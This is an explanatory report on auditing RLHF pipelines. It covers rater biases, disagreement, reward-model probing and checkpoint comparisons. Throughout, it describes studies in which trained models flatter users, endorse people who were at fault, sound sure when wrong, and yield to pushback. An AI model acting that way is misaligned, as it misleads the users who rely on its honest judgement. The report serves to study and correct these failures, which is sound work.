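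They then tested whether raters prefer such words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts. The two abstracts in each pair had the same subject and similar length, but one used many of the overused words and the other used few. They recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After removing inattentive and hurried participants, they had 4,039 ratings. Raters chose the abstract with more of the overused words in 52.4% of comparisons.

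The headline test overstates the evidence because it treats all the ratings as independent, though each person gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which could easily be chance. Pairs in which the word-heavy version contained "nuanced", the most overused word, went slightly the other way, at 46.6%.

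Even a real preference of that size would probably not explain the whole effect. Under the odds rule with β at 0.2, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of the favoured text by about 1.6, far less than 80. Either optimisation was much stronger than that, or something else contributed, such as the example answers used in SFT. Juzek and Ward can't say whether age, dialect or a habit of skimming unfamiliar text would explain the raters' choices. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the argument from words to a sentence pattern in which a writer denies one thing to assert another. It concedes that attributing this pattern to human feedback is an inference.

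A lab can look for quirks that raters share by having a different group, such as users, label the same pairs. If the members of each group agree with each other but the two groups disagree, the raters' shared habits are a likely cause.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 disagreements from each of their datasets to build a list of causes. The table gives the share of disagreements linked to each cause, leaving out disputes about refusals. One disagreement can have several causes.

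| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and that treating it as noise is a mistake. The conclusion is plausible, but the method can't fully support it. Reading a pair of responses shows how they differ, but a dispute over length could come from lasting tastes or from choices the same raters would reverse next week. Having the same raters label the pairs again would help separate the two.

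Disputes about errors deserve special attention because a majority vote can discard the most useful label, as when only one rater in four notices an invented fact. An auditor should have an expert check a sample of lone dissents before treating them as mistakes.

Some disagreement also comes from forcing people to choose one response. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or unacceptable, with three responses and three judges per prompt. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

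The study is too small to support conclusions about a whole country, and its main figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-approved response. The result doesn't establish that cultural differences explain the pattern. The study still shows how much approval a forced choice can hide, since someone who finds both answers acceptable has to reject one.

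### How reward models score contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when people are divided between them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and measured the average probability that each model assigned to the response it favoured. When they trained on majority votes from MultiPref, the average was 0.786 for pairs with high agreement and 0.798 for contested pairs. When they trained on every individual label, the figures fell to 0.669 and 0.663. Training on individual labels made the model less confident on both kinds of pair, but its confidence was still nearly the same for each.

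RL then magnifies the difference, so a modest majority among raters can determine almost everything that users see. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two responses and a reward model predicts this exactly. If β is 0.2 and the responses start out equally common, the odds rule raises the majority's favourite to 88% of responses. If the reward model wrongly predicts an 80–20 split, the favourite rises to 99.9%.

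The team also trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, with a wide range indicating that people would disagree. The best of these models detected contested pairs with an AUC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, while ordinary reward models scored slightly below 0.5, the level of random guessing. Even the best model would still miss many contested pairs, so collecting several labels for a sample of pairs is better than relying on predicted disagreement.

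Replacing the raters with a language model doesn't solve the problem, because the lab gets clear answers but loses the evidence that people were divided. An automatic judge picked a winner about as often in contested MultiPref pairs (73.8%) as in pairs with high agreement (73.1%). Where people disagreed about whether the model should refuse, the judge favoured the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

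### Whether to discard contested labels

One way to handle disagreement is to train only on pairs where all raters agree. Nie and colleagues tested this for Meta's character chatbots. Three people labelled each pair in a set drawn from user traffic, and the team trained reward models on three versions of the data. The table shows the accuracy of the reward models that score one response at a time.

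| Training data | Accuracy on one random label per pair | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels for every pair | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Discarding the contested pairs brought no clear benefit, even on the unanimous test. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, so a model can learn a common preference from noisy labels. Careful labelling mattered more for evaluation than for training, since the test with one label per pair showed barely any improvement from training. A lab that can afford triple labels for only some of its data should use them for the test set.

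Nie and colleagues warn that the result concerns engagement, which is subjective, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. They themselves kept only high-consensus data when training the model to generate images. The unanimous test also contains none of the pairs that people disagree about, so two reward models could do equally well on it and still rank every disputed pair in opposite orders.

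### Hidden context

Labs that keep contested labels still have to combine them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, income or mood, or the instructions the rater received.

When raters disagree, a Bradley-Terry model trained on their comparisons provably ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

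Suppose raters rank three replies to the weak business plan. Reply A is blunt, B is tactful and C is pure praise. Sixty percent of the raters rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third.

| Reply | Chance of beating A | Chance of beating B | Chance of beating C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B (tactful) | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
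| C (praise) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

The fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, although most people put A first and A would beat either rival in a direct vote. The model scores B about 0.3 points above A, which amounts to predicting that 58% of people prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A.

The outcome also depends on which replies the lab includes. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, makes B the winner because B beats C every time and A doesn't. An auditor should therefore check whether a reward model's preferences change when the mix of candidate replies changes.

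Raters can exploit this rule. If the 60% who like A falsely ranked C above B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A would win. That takes coordination, which seems more likely among users of a public voting site than among paid raters.

Borda count also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but a minority may miss information they need to afford college. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when context is hidden, no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

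They propose detecting hidden context with a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. From these predictions they calculate:

r² = variation between responses' average scores ÷ (that variation + average variation within a response's range)

A low r² means that the text explains little of the variation in scores. The method was tested on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. One version gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. Another gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because r² depends so much on the version, an auditor should compare datasets using the same version and not look for a universal threshold. The measure also can't identify the missing context, so someone has to read the responses with the widest ranges.

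### What a mixed population teaches a model

The theory predicts that a model that can't tell users apart will learn some kind of average, but it doesn't predict how the model will behave. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* tests this directly. Zhang, Xie and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in conversations with simulated users. Another language model played the users and reported their emotions, and the final emotion score was the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model being trained didn't know which ones.

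Across ten training runs, the team set the share of these validation-seekers at 0%, 12%, 24.6% (the default in the public training environment they used) or 50%. They tested each model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Half the posters were at fault. The team counted a reply as an endorsement if it told the poster they weren't in the wrong and didn't point out any fault of theirs.

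The original model endorsed 34% of at-fault posters, and training without validation-seekers left that almost unchanged. Each 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers raised the figure by 3 to 4 points, depending on which language model judged the replies.

There are two ways this could happen. The model might have become worse at recognising who was at fault, or it might have become readier to endorse everybody. Signal-detection theory separates them. Discrimination, written d′, measures how differently the model treats the two groups, and the criterion, c, measures how reluctant it is to endorse anyone:

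d′ = z(endorsement rate, not at fault) − z(endorsement rate, at fault)

c = −½ × [z(endorsement rate, not at fault) + z(endorsement rate, at fault)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The original model endorsed 61% of posters who weren't at fault and 34% of those who were, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered c by 0.46 according to one judge and 0.69 according to the other, while d′ did not fall. If c drops by 0.46 and d′ stays the same, the model still distinguishes the two groups as well as before, but it endorses about 77% of posters who weren't at fault and 52% of those who were.

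Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. When at-fault posters asked the model to tell them directly if they were in the wrong, endorsement rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points when they didn't ask, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The original model had barely responded to such requests either.

When the team gave the model each user's goal during training, it behaved more like the models that Williams and colleagues trained to target susceptible users. It endorsed validation-seekers almost every time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other users less than the original model had. This information therefore changed whom the model flattered, but its endorsements were no better at reflecting whether users were at fault.

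Changing the source of the reward helped only a little. The team replaced the emotion score with a language model's rating of the whole conversation. The rater was not told the user's goal or instructed to reward agreement. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the gap between models trained with 50% validation-seekers and models trained with none fell from 17 points to 13. The conversations showed how pleased the users were, so users' preferences probably still influenced the ratings. A lab that replaces thumbs-up clicks with an AI grader could have the same problem if the grader's input includes users' reactions.

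Standard benchmarks didn't detect the change. Scores on a common sycophancy test stayed within about 4 points of the original Qwen model's. Scores on a test of validation didn't rise because the test also counted warm replies that named the poster's fault. Scores on a test of emotional intelligence varied, but not with the share of validation-seekers. To detect the shift, the team had to separate people who were at fault from people who weren't, and include requests for honesty.

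The controlled results come from small models and simulated users, and nobody has shown the same shift with real users. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar rise, but one Llama run without any validation-seekers also rose by 6 points, so the user mix can't explain the whole rise. Five of six usable public models trained for empathy also endorsed at-fault posters more often than their base models did when the posters asked for honesty. But these models differ from their base models in many ways, and a preregistered prediction about two of them held for only one.

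A lab with real feedback could run the experiment by interviewing a sample of users about what they want, then training copies of a model on different mixes of their ratings. If the mix shifts the model's criterion for endorsement but not its ability to tell when someone is at fault, teaching it to recognise fault won't help, because it already can. Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest auditing the mix of users or adding users who reward being challenged. They haven't shown that either works, and the endorsement penalties they tried gave different results across training runs.

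## Probing reward models for unintended preferences

A lab can test a reward model far more thoroughly than it can test the raters whose labels trained it. Scoring thousands of responses to the same prompt costs very little, so an auditor can run experiments that would be impractical with people, such as changing one feature of a response and measuring the effect on the score.

### Changing one feature at a time

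A counterfactual pair is two responses that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. Ordinary preference pairs rarely isolate a feature; for example, a longer answer is often more complete too. To test whether a reward model scores flattery higher, an auditor could take a candid reply to a business plan, write a second version that adds praise but keeps the same advice, and score both.

A language model told to add jargon to a response may also tidy the grammar or lengthen the answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues reduced this problem by rewriting twice. GPT-4o first rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so GPT-4o's incidental changes affected both.

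They tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each one they made 100 pairs, and three people judged every pair. Two measures summarise the results:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's

The team studied four public reward models and three commercial language models used as judges. The models preferred the list-formatted version in 89.5% of pairs and the more verbose version in 60.1%. List formatting still had the lowest miscalibration of any feature for the reward models, at about 15%, because people liked the lists too. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon, so flipping a coin would have matched people's choices more often than the models did. The average across all features was 39.4%.

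An auditor needs to measure both skew and miscalibration because a reward model can match people's overall skew and still disagree with them on individual pairs. Suppose a reward model and the human majority each choose the flattering version in 50 pairs out of 100, but only 30 of those pairs are the same. Skew is 50% for both, yet they disagree on 40 pairs. The sycophancy results were similar, in that the reward models' skew was close to people's but their miscalibration was about 41%.

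People's choices are also an imperfect standard. In this study people chose the sycophantic version about half the time, so a reward model that copied them perfectly would have zero miscalibration and still reward a lot of sycophancy. For factual questions, an auditor can use the correct answer as the standard instead. The language-model judges chose the sycophantic version more often than people did, in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, which matters to any lab that replaces its raters with such judges.

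With 100 pairs per feature, the 95% margin of error on one model's skew is about ten percentage points when the true figure is near 50%. A lab can score thousands of pairs and needs people only for a sample.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly each feature correlated with the choices made by a strong reward model and by people. Across the five features, the average correlation was +0.36 for the model and −0.12 for people. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices, but the difference in sign matters more, because it shows that people, on average, mildly disliked what the model favoured.

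Part of the explanation lies in the preference data. All four reward models learned from Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 of those pairs, when only one response used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models favoured jargon far more than people did in the counterfactual pairs. Evidently, a slight bias in the labels can become a strong preference in the model. The comparison is imperfect because jargon is easier to notice when nothing else differs, so people may have penalised it more in the counterfactual pairs.

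### Correcting a known bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to reduce miscalibration by training the reward models on counterfactual pairs. They took preference pairs in which neither response showed the feature and added it to the rejected response. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Almost all the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting. The reward models had already chosen the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, so training against sycophancy moved them further from human preferences. That is a failure only if the lab wants its reward model to choose sycophantic responses as often as people do.

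Efforts to remove the preference for long answers have already overcorrected in some reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking. On grade-school mathematics problems, it compared each model's scores for an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer. An unbiased model would rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often at either length. The oldest model favoured verbosity. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised verbosity, sometimes enough to prefer an incorrect answer to a long correct one.

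The team also tested expressions of doubt. For a reward model that is competent at a task, they argue, the scores should follow this order:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five reward models scored a direct wrong answer above the same answer prefixed with an admission of uncertainty, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one. RL against such a model would reward a policy for sounding sure when it is wrong. Raters' labels can create the same incentive, as those in HH-RLHF showed.

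Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases without retraining. Their method uses a probe, meaning a direction in a model's internal activations that represents a concept. To find the direction for hedging, they averaged the reward model's final activations on hedged answers, averaged them on direct answers, and subtracted one from the other. They scaled the result to length one and called it p. For a response with activations h, the correction is:

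corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how strongly the response points in the hedging direction, and the subtraction sets that to zero. Most reward models compute their score as a weighted sum of these activations, with weights w. For those, the correction works out as:

new score = old score − (p · h) × (w · p)

The last factor is how much the score originally depended on hedging. If it didn't depend on hedging, w · p is zero and nothing changes.

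The correction reduced the biases linked to length, uncertainty and answer order, with no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. After the correction for hedging, the reward models preferred direct answers on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong, which is close to what a lab would want. The correction did not work well for sycophancy or for sensitivity to writing that resembles a particular language model's style. Fein and colleagues say this is because these concepts depend on context and overlap with others. For example, agreement is right when the user is right, so a correction that removes one fixed direction for agreement would penalise some accurate answers along with the flattering ones.

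### Searching for preferences nobody listed

All of these tests require somebody to name the feature first. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to suggest features. Given a prompt, two responses and which response the reward model scored higher, the explainer proposes specific behaviours that might account for the difference in score.

Plausible explanations are easy to produce, so the team tested each proposal with two edits. A second language model added the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower that score. The team then trained the explainer further with DPO, using the proposals that passed both tests as preferred examples and an equal number that didn't as rejected ones.

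Between 38 and 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Without this training, 35 to 38% of GPT-4o's proposals passed. About 25% would pass if edits moved scores up or down at random, so the method clearly does better than chance, but more than half of its confident explanations still fail. Passing also doesn't prove an explanation right, because a clumsy edit to a good response may lower its score whatever the edit removed. An auditor can guard against this with control edits that change as much text but leave the suspect feature alone, or with the double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues used.

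From 50 response pairs scored by one reward model, He and colleagues identified six suspect preferences:

- padding an answer without adding substance
- formal or prestigious wording
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- mentioning adjacent topics nobody asked about
- assertive phrasing
- precise statements of uncertainty

The last one would be easy to miss, because calibrated uncertainty is normally good. In the paper's example, a plain prediction of about 70% accuracy gains a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" that nothing in the prompt supports. Someone looking only for overconfidence would probably count that as an improvement.

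Retraining the reward model using these findings raised its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking from 70.2 to 78.7, but training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on finding the right biases.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) use language models to repeatedly propose and validate hypotheses about a reward model's biases, according to He and colleagues. Anyone running such a search should set some prompts aside for a final test, because if 200 false hypotheses each have a 5% chance of passing validation by luck, about ten will pass.

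An auditor can also search inside the reward model by training a sparse autoencoder on its final activations. When the score is a weighted sum of those activations, each feature's contribution is easy to calculate:

contribution = feature's activation × (w · feature's direction)

The auditor can rank the features by contribution and read the responses where the largest ones are active. Switching a feature off and scoring the response again can confirm that the feature affects the score, but not that the auditor has described it correctly. A feature labelled "warm tone" might respond to exclamation marks instead. Testing the description requires new text, so the auditor should write counterfactual pairs based on it and check that both the feature and the score change as predicted. The same test works for features found in the preference data before training.

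### Preferences inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so some of the reward model's preferences come from pretraining rather than from the labels.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply. This method covers all single-token answers, so nobody has to guess which ones to test. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

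To test this more broadly, the team used 54 versions of such questions, along with lists of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends", concern relationships. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When the questions were about the worst thing instead, the pattern reversed. The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, even before they were trained as assistants.

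Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed early, stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. On a different dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs closed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but a model based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also still differed strikingly, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

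The result implies that a reward model keeps the preferences it already had wherever paired responses never differ, so a lab could check every label, find nothing wrong, and still train a reward model with a preference that none of its raters expressed. A preference for freedom over love isn't misalignment, though, and one-word answers are very different from a conversation about a business plan.

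An auditor can find such preferences by training two reward models from different base models on the same labels, then looking for pairs of responses they rank in opposite orders. The labels can't have determined those rankings. This won't reveal a bias that both base models share, so the auditor should also test the features of greatest concern directly. Scoring the same counterfactual pairs at several points in training helps identify where a preference came from. A preference that is strongest at the start and fades probably came from the base model, while one that grows probably came from the data.

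### Why average scores mislead

Suppose an auditor finds that a reward model scores flattering answers lower than candid ones on average. Training against it can still make flattery more common, because RL and best-of-N sampling favour the responses with the very highest scores. Shapira and colleagues give the exact condition. With β as the strength of the KL penalty:

m₁ = average of e^(r/β) over responses that show the behaviour

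m₀ = average of e^(r/β) over responses that don't

new odds of the behaviour = old odds × m₁ ÷ m₀

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. The exponential makes high scores count far more than low ones, increasingly so as β shrinks. When β is very large, the condition reduces to comparing ordinary averages.

Let u be the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. Best-of-N sampling makes the behaviour more common when the average weight, u^(N−1), is higher among responses that show it than among those that don't. With N = 64, the weight is almost zero for a response at the median and about 0.53 for one at the 99th percentile.

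Here is a small example, adapted from one in the paper. A user has stated a false belief, and 20% of the policy's responses agree with it. Every response that corrects the user scores 1. Of the responses that agree, 95% score 0 and 5% score 2, perhaps because they are unusually eloquent. Agreement averages 0.1, far below the 1.0 for corrections, and a randomly chosen agreeing response beats a correction only 5% of the time. At β = 0.2:

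m₁ = 0.95 × e⁰ + 0.05 × e¹⁰ ≈ 1,102

m₀ = e⁵ ≈ 148

The odds of agreement therefore rise by a factor of about 7.4. The table shows how the result depends on the strength of optimisation.

| Optimisation | Share of responses that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| RL with β = 1 | 11% |
| RL with β = 0.2 | 65% |
| Best of 4 | 4% |
| Best of 16 | 15% |
| Best of 64 | 47% |
| Best of 256 | 92% |

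A lab that tested only best-of-4 would wrongly conclude that this reward model reduces sycophancy. The opposite error is also possible, because a reward model that favoured agreement on average could still reduce sycophancy under strong optimisation if a few corrections had extremely high scores.

Counting wins has a related weakness, since it ignores how large they are. If agreeing responses score 1 point higher in nine comparisons out of ten and 20 points lower in the tenth, the skew is 90%, but their average score is 1.1 points lower. An auditor should report the skew, the average gap and the condition on the highest scores, since any one of them can be misleading alone.

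The highest scores are also the hardest to measure. If only 1% of agreeing responses have extreme scores, a sample of 64 will contain none of them about half the time. Shapira and colleagues used samples of that size, which were enough to estimate averages but not to rule out rare extreme scores. They also told the model explicitly to agree or to correct, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding partly to the encouraging style those instructions produced. To measure what training would do, an auditor should add a large sample of responses that the policy wrote without such instructions.

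The same formula gives the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop it growing:

penalty = β × ln(m₁ ÷ m₀)

In the example, the required penalty is about 0.4 at β = 0.2, while at β = 1 no penalty is needed. A penalty that works at one strength of optimisation may therefore be too weak at another. The penalty also requires a detector that identifies responses that endorse a false belief, and a policy under pressure may learn to endorse it in ways the detector misses.

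### When matched pairs and real samples disagree

Counterfactual pairs are also limited because they measure how much a feature contributes to the reward when everything else stays the same, but in a policy's real output, features vary together.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) measure this clearly in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a policy so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse answers didn't, then tested four public reward models unconnected with that policy in two ways. The first test used matched pairs of responses with similar content, only one of which used the word repeatedly. The second used best-of-N sampling, with the reward models scoring the policy's own responses. Each reward model has its own scale, so the scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

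| Reward model | Matched pairs where it preferred the "AI" version | Average score in sampling, with "AI" | Average score in sampling, without "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

All four reward models scored responses containing the word lower in matched pairs, but higher on average among the policy's own responses. Best-of-N sampling therefore made the word more common as N grew. With Skywork, the word lowered the average score by about 4.5 points in matched pairs, but sampled responses containing it scored about 31 points higher on average than those without it, because they were better answers.

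The researchers built this link between word and quality on purpose, so the results don't show how often such links arise naturally. One could arise if a policy wrote its most careful answers in a warm, admiring tone because its SFT examples did. A reward model that doesn't reward admiration itself would then still select for that tone, because it accompanies the better answers.

The remedy depends on which test shows a problem. If matched pairs show that flattery itself raises the reward model's scores, the lab should fix the reward model. If only the sampling test shows flattery increasing, the reward model may be working properly and the problem may be in the answers it is given to score. The lab could then train the policy to give equally good answers without the flattery, so that a candid answer can get the top score.

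A best-of-N check is cheap because it needs no training run. The auditor draws several hundred responses to each prompt from the policy that the lab intends to train, scores them, and labels each one for the behaviour. One set of samples is enough to estimate the result for many values of N:

share showing the behaviour after best-of-N = average of [b × N × u^(N−1)]

Here b is 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate becomes unreliable as N approaches the number of samples, because it then depends on a handful of responses. The check also can't predict everything RL will do, because RL can train a policy to write responses that the original policy would almost never produce.

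### Checking the correction too

Labs should repeat the check after fixing a bias, because removing one can make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Llama model with RL against a strong public reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. The responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell, although accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Runs without the penalty showed neither problem, so the penalty caused both.

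Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence, but part of the explanation may be simpler. Hedges take up tokens, so penalising length also penalises hedging. In either case, a lab that measured only length would have judged the penalty a success.

They also prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can reliably separate a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers quality, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. Optimisation moves the policy towards responses that may be rare in the fixed set, so two corrections can look identical on that set but produce different policies. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they reviewed reports enough evidence that its method removed a bias rather than moving it.

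They advise testing each correction on at least two policies, using best-of-N sampling or training, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. For the length penalty, a lab would compare the winning responses with and without it at several values of N. If the shorter winners also contained fewer admissions of doubt and more wrong answers, the lab would discover these side effects before training anything.

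## Tracing a behaviour to the training stage and reward that caused it

Some faults pass every check on the ratings, preference data and reward models, and nobody notices them until people are using the model. The auditor then has to trace the behaviour first to the training stage where it became more common, and then to the reward or data that caused it.

An auditor should first check whether the prompt is causing the behaviour. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with messages that invited agreement with a doubtful claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The auditor should replay the suspect conversations without memory,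 profiles or custom instructions. If the behaviour disappears, the quickest fix may be to change the user information the model receives.

### Comparing checkpoints

The auditor gives the same prompts to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and looks for the stage where the behaviour increases. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophancy, using three small open models whose developers had released a checkpoint from each stage.

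They ran three tests. In the pushback test, the model gives a right answer and then faces an argument for a wrong one, and the score is how often it gives in. In the opinion test, users describe their views and then ask a question, and the score is how often the model sides with them (50% is neutral). The advice score averages how often the model shows several habits, such as validating the user's feelings and avoiding direct guidance. All scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

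| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
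| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly arises before preference training, the stage researchers usually blame. Their evidence is that every model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

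The 92% figure, which comes from Tülu 3's opinion scores, understates the importance of preference training because it compares score levels, and the pretrained models already scored high. Tülu 3 gained 19.9 points between pretraining and the end of DPO, and 7.2 of those points, more than a third, came from DPO. An auditor should assign responsibility using the change in score during each stage.

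Surprisingly, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions after SFT, 11.7 points, came in Olmo 3's final stage, which used RL on automatically checkable answers. A lab that assumed such rewards couldn't encourage flattery would have skipped this stage when looking for the cause.

The auditor also needs checkpoints from immediately before and after each stage, as the length of Apertus's replies showed. SmolLM3 scored 65.9% on the pushback test after pretraining, 24.5% after an intermediate stage of training on reasoning, and 53.4% after SFT. SFT therefore more than doubled the score, and lower scores are better on this test. An auditor with only the pretraining and SFT checkpoints would see an improvement instead.

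### What total scores hide

Olmo 3's advice score rose only 4 points during DPO, but some individual behaviours changed far more. On Reddit posts whose authors were in the wrong, the share of replies that validated the author rose from 74% to 88%, and the share that avoided direct guidance rose from 66% to 84%, while the share that accepted the author's framing fell from 88% to 71%. Of these three measures, the average in the table includes only validation.

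Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found a similar problem with individual questions. They followed 741 checkpoints from 30 open models. In each trial, they showed the model a short moral story along with a verdict, written by the researchers as if it were the model's own. In one story, somebody puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and the planted verdict is "wrong". The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. The measure of yielding is:

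capitulation = chance of changing the verdict after disagreement − chance of changing it after a neutral remark

The subtraction matters because, at the end of Olmo 3's first pretraining stage, the model changed its verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark, which is instability rather than sycophancy. The pushback test that Yang and colleagues used has no such control, so some of the pretrained models' high scores may also reflect instability.

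Even with the control, most models already capitulated before post-training, which supports Yang and colleagues. In Olmo 3, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when the developers added instruction-style text late in pretraining. In Apertus, it rose during supervised fine-tuning. Between the end of pretraining and release, capitulation changed by a median of 0.11, rising in some models and falling in others.

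But the questions on which a model yields changed a lot during post-training. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts the released model's weak spots, on a scale where 0 means it adds nothing to what behaviour without pressure already predicts and 1 means perfect prediction. Olmo 3's pretraining checkpoints scored at most 0.15, its SFT checkpoint 0.53 and its DPO checkpoint 0.92. DPO can therefore change which questions the model yields on while leaving the total almost unchanged. If the model stops yielding on film trivia and starts yielding on medical dosages, it becomes more dangerous even if its average score stays the same. Auditors should keep the result for every prompt and read the ones that changed.

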